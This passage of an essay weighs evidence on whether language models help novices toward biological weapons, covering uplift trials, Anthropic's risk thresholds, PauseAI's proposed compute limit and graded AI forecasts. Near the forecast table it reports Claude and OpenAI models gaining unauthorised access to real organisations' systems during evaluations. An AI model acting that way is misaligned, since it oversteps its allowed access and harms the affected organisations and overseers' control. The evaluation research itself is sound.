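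1a3orn found no good evidence on either point. In the most-cited experiment, students without advanced scientific training asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic and got alarming answers. The experiment had no comparison group using an ordinary search engine, and 1a3orn found most of the same information in a handful of searches. A newer experiment by the non-profit SecureBio used a copy of Meta's Llama 2 with its safeguards trained away, but it also had no search group. The remaining evidence was statements from Anthropic, which relied on data that nobody outside the company could see.

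Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that several AI researchers shared the essay. One of the SecureBio paper's authors replied in the comments, agreeing that a search group would have made the study more rigorous and that the paper did not show current open models significantly raised the risk from non-experts. But the author stood by the warning about future models, and asked whether sceptics would bet on language models having almost no effect on ordinary biology research in the next three to ten years.

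Other commenters thought 1a3orn had exaggerated the policy paper's claims. The paper stated in a footnote that it did not claim existing models were already too risky. 1a3orn had also suggested that Open Philanthropy, the charity that funded much of this research, might have been paying for a conclusion it already wanted. A commenter at another organisation it funded could recall only one case of the charity asking for particular work. Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute behind a paper that 1a3orn cited approvingly. So 1a3orn was right about the evidence available in 2023, but did not show that anyone had arranged the result.

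Anthropic later ran a trial with a control group that had only basic internet resources. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of eight to ten people who had up to two days to write a plan. It lists no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

### A trial with 153 beginners

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues made the comparison that 1a3orn had found missing, and did so in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, everyone worked without human guidance on five laboratory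 tasks that together stood in for work someone could misuse. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

The main measure was how many people completed a sequence of three of the tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The models may still have helped. People with models did better on four of the five tasks, though in the main analysis none of these differences was large enough to rule out chance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with a model than without one. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, a slight hindrance, to 2.62.

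The range is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also simplified some tasks, supplied the laboratory and materials, and did not ask participants to join the steps into a complete project. They warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

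On computer-based tasks, models of the same generation helped far more. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026) gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems and found that models made them 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet. The beginners with models beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher on their own than when beginners used them.

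One explanation is that laboratory work takes practical skill, which text can't easily teach. A commenter with a degree in molecular biology had argued this under 1a3orn's essay, writing that "accurately following a series of instructions is hard actually!" The low success rates in both of Hong and colleagues' groups support this claim.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026 by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, offered another explanation. The researchers re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks for one of the tasks. The original analysis had credited 56 participants who had access to models with choosing the right materials. But some had ordered several options and then used the wrong ones, and only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded,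 a rate of 41%, compared with 21% when all 56 are counted. Mistakes in planning, including bad advice from the models, therefore account for part of what had looked like a lack of practical skill.

The 41% may overstate what other beginners would achieve, because people who planned correctly were perhaps more able to begin with. SecureBio also has a long-standing interest in the question, having run the Llama 2 experiment that 1a3orn criticised. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes, which is a good reason to expect a larger benefit if someone repeated the trial today.

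### Why Anthropic can still treat its models as dangerous

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would treat Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports on the model's tests and safeguards, a model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 had not reached the higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns whether a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.

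This does not contradict Hong and colleagues' result. Their trial mostly tested models that were more than a year older, and it measured whether beginners finished more often on average, whereas Anthropic had to choose safeguards before anyone could know how much the model would help. In its report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passed the lower threshold, and that it had "conservatively treated" earlier models as passing. Sonnet 4.6 was one of these, yet in June 2026 Anthropic described the newer Sonnet 5's help to people without the necessary ability as "limited".

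Treating a model as CB-1 is therefore partly a precaution. Anthropic was firmer about Claude Mythos 5.1, judging in the system card that the model has this ability, though "with some uncertainty".

An effect that is too small for a trial to detect can still matter. Suppose a model raises a beginner's chance of success from 5% to 7%, the 1.4-fold increase that Hong and colleagues estimated. In a trial with 75 people per group, about four would succeed without the model and five with it, which looks like no difference. But if 1,000 people tried, 20 more would succeed with the model than without it. A company can reasonably guard against such an effect without proof that it exists.

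Outsiders still can't see much of the evidence, so they have less reason to rely on Anthropic's judgement. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model had probably not reached the higher threshold, but objects that this conclusion may have depended on fewer than ten experts. It also finds no sign that Anthropic had asked anyone outside the company to check the conclusion. For Opus 5, Anthropic used only automated tests. 1a3orn's complaint about unseen data is still partly justified three years later.

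It also makes Anthropic's forecast hard to assess. In 2023 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress that in two to three years there would be "a substantial risk" of AI filling in all the missing steps towards a biological attack, unless developers added safeguards. Two years later, most of Hong and colleagues' beginners failed with or without a model. After three years Anthropic was treating its models as able to give significant help, but it was then judging its own prediction. It is not yet clear whether the forecast was right, and it may never be, because Amodei predicted a risk rather than an event.

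Neither the trial nor the lower threshold provides much evidence about people who are already experts. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. This is evidence that trained people may seek such help, but it doesn't show that anyone built a weapon. Anthropic could cut these users off because Claude is a closed model.

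### PauseAI's threshold of 1 billion weights

PauseAI's best-known technical weakness is its proposal that an international agency approve new training runs "above a certain size (e.g. 1 billion parameters)". "Parameters" here means weights. PauseAI dated the text October 2024, and the clause was still on its website in May 2026, more than a year after the group stopped using GPT-4 as the limit in its headline demand.

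PauseAI would not ban all models of this size. The ban in the same document begins at roughly GPT-4's level. In *Mitigating pause failures*, PauseAI explains that approvals would let people learn from bigger systems whose safety they can assure. It also says that it does not rely on size alone, because better algorithms may make small models dangerous.

But the figure is far too low for the purpose. A common rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens per weight, or 20 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights. At six operations per weight per token, training takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. One NVIDIA H100 that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second would finish in about three and a half days. The ban's limit of 10^25 operations is more than 80,000 times the total for this model. Even the full GPT-2 of 2019, with 1.5 billion weights, would have needed approval.

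The agency would have to rule on student projects. It might also have to rule on hobbyists' projects, because PauseAI does not say whether fine-tuning counts as a new training run. If it does, someone adapting an 8-billion-parameter model at home would need international approval. PauseAI exempts narrow systems such as medical image recognition from the ban, but does not clearly exempt them from the approval rule.

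PauseAI gave the number only as an example, so it could raise the number without giving up anything important. Its old limit at GPT-4's level has also turned out to be a poor marker of danger, since people have used much stronger models for years without a catastrophe. This does not refute PauseAI's principle, because it had asked for a guarantee of safety rather than predicting a disaster.

### What sceptics and open-source developers predicted

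In the 2023 discussion, 1a3orn wrote that they "mostly don't expect big breakthroughs to come from LLMs" (large language models). Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. 1a3orn's forecast was wrong as a general claim, but 1a3orn was discussing biology, and results in mathematics don't settle what models can do there.

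Another commenter, who supported open source, had warned allies that "AI isn't useful for making bioweapons" was "ultimately a losing argument", because AI was becoming useful for so many things. The commenter wanted to know whether AI helped weapon-makers more than it helped everyone else. This advice has held up well, and the commenter's question is close to that of whether a release favours attackers or defenders.

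Several other dated predictions, from both sides, are now possible to judge.

| Who and when | Prediction or claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeremy Howard, February 2019 | Others would probably need at least a couple of months to copy GPT-2 | Two students published a copy in August | Right |
| EleutherAI, 2021 | Models of GPT-3's scale could not end the world | Many developers published stronger models without a catastrophe | Right |
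| Yann LeCun, 2023 | AI-assisted cyberattacks and pathogens belong in a James Bond plot | Models learned to break into real networks | Wrong about hacking, undecided about pathogens |
| Howard, July 2023 | "We have time", citing a chance below 1% of transformative AI by 2043 | Few forecasters would now give so low a figure | Undecided, but looks much too low |
| Kapoor and colleagues, February 2024 | Open models add little risk in automated searches for software flaws | Open models became strong at building attacks | Right when made, now out of date |
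| Zvi Mowshowitz, July 2026 | Open models would match Mythos at hacking within a year | Kimi K3.1 Pro did so in about three months | Right, though slower than events |

The claim that language models would stay too weak to be dangerous has proved wrong about hacking. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own tests. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems.

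The claim that open releases would do no serious harm was wrong about faked sexual images, as Kapoor and colleagues' assessment shows, but no one has publicly traced a mass-casualty attack to an open model. Advocates have also overstated the harm. According to a comment on 1a3orn's essay, a co-author of the SecureBio paper was saying in 2023 that the release of Llama 2 had harmed everyone on Earth, apparently by raising biological risk. Hong and colleagues' trial makes that hard to believe, because much stronger models made little difference to beginners.

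There is less evidence on whether limits would end open development. A commenter in November 2023 thought it "quite possible" that governments would ban open models above GPT-4's capability within two years. Two years later, DeepSeek and OpenAI had both published such models. The prediction made by SB 1047's opponents was never tested, because the governor vetoed the bill. The milder laws now in force in Europe and California did not stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3. 1a3orn predicted that compulsory insurance against catastrophes would amount to a ban, since hardly anyone could afford to release a model. That is plausible for volunteers who earn nothing from their work, but neither the European nor the Californian laws require such insurance.

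The SecureBio researchers had given Llama 2 extra training on published research papers, and they wrote in a revised version of their paper that the model had learned nothing from this training. 1a3orn replied that, if so, developers could safely publish a model that had never been trained on such material, an idea that open-source developers later tested. The filtering experiments by O'Brien and colleagues in 2025 partly support it, though only for small models.

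### Whether experts forecast better

Open-source developers who call advocates non-experts often assume that people with technical knowledge make better predictions. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared his own forecasts and those of several groups with about 18 months of actual progress. The table shows some of the results.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
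| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 (median) | Apparently September 2026 |

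Superforecasters, who have the best records of forecasting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders came closest, though they were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, listeners should have expected it in six to 18 months.

Technical standing was only loosely associated with accuracy. Todd's two benchmark forecasts in the table were far too low, but still higher than most experts' forecasts. The researchers who expected a famous problem to remain unsolved until 2054 had all published at leading conferences, and they were apparently wrong by about 28 years. In July 2025, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt foresaw the progress in mathematics, a forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". Company leaders may have forecast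 well because they see unreleased models, rather than because they are more skilled. They also profit when people expect fast progress.

Other scorecards are more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. For example, forecasters expected a FrontierMath score of 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their clearest miss was on a hacking benchmark, where they were 20 percentage points too low. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75%.

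Famous experts have also made forecasts that missed badly. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts as failures Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by 2025. The site grades only the most prominent predictions, so its overall success rate of one in five is weak evidence about experts in general. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini describes asking people for ranges they were 90% sure of. Many gave ranges so narrow that at most half could turn out right, and he found this overconfidence on every question.

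On the questions Todd scored, the public underestimated what AI would soon do. This counts against a common form of the non-expert objection, that people outside the field exaggerate what AI will soon do. But Todd did not score safety campaigners as a group, and almost none of the questions were about harm.

### What a record of correct claims can show

A good record is a reason to listen to someone's next claim on the same subject, if the record is long enough. If 100 people answered five yes-or-no questions by flipping coins, about 19 of them would get at least four right and look like good forecasters.

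Todd attributes the forecasts of slow progress partly to uncertainty in early 2025 over whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last. It did last, and anyone who had expected this would have made good forecasts about mathematics, programming and task length. Those forecasts count as closer to one correct judgement than to three, because they all depend on the same assumption.

Skill at predicting benchmark scores may not carry over to predicting harm. A score depends on the model, but harm also depends on who wants to cause it, what else they need and how well others defend themselves. 1a3orn's test of whether information is the main obstacle concerns these other factors, so a forecaster could predict every score in Todd's table correctly and still be unable to apply it.

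Many years without a disaster are weak evidence that the risk of a rare one is zero. Greenblatt's estimate in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* implies that open models able to help amateurs significantly would add roughly a 0.3% chance of a severe pandemic each year. If that is correct, the chance of ten years passing without one of these extra pandemics is about 97% (0.997^10). Ten such years would therefore be consistent with both Greenblatt's estimate and a sceptic's prediction that no such pandemic would occur. They would be strong evidence against an estimate of 30% a year, which implies only about a 3% chance of ten years without one.

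People who said that current models were harmless were right about GPT-2, GPT-3 and, as far as anyone can tell, Llama 2. That is good evidence about models of similar ability, but much weaker evidence about Kimi K3.1 Pro, which can attack company networks in ways that none of those models could.
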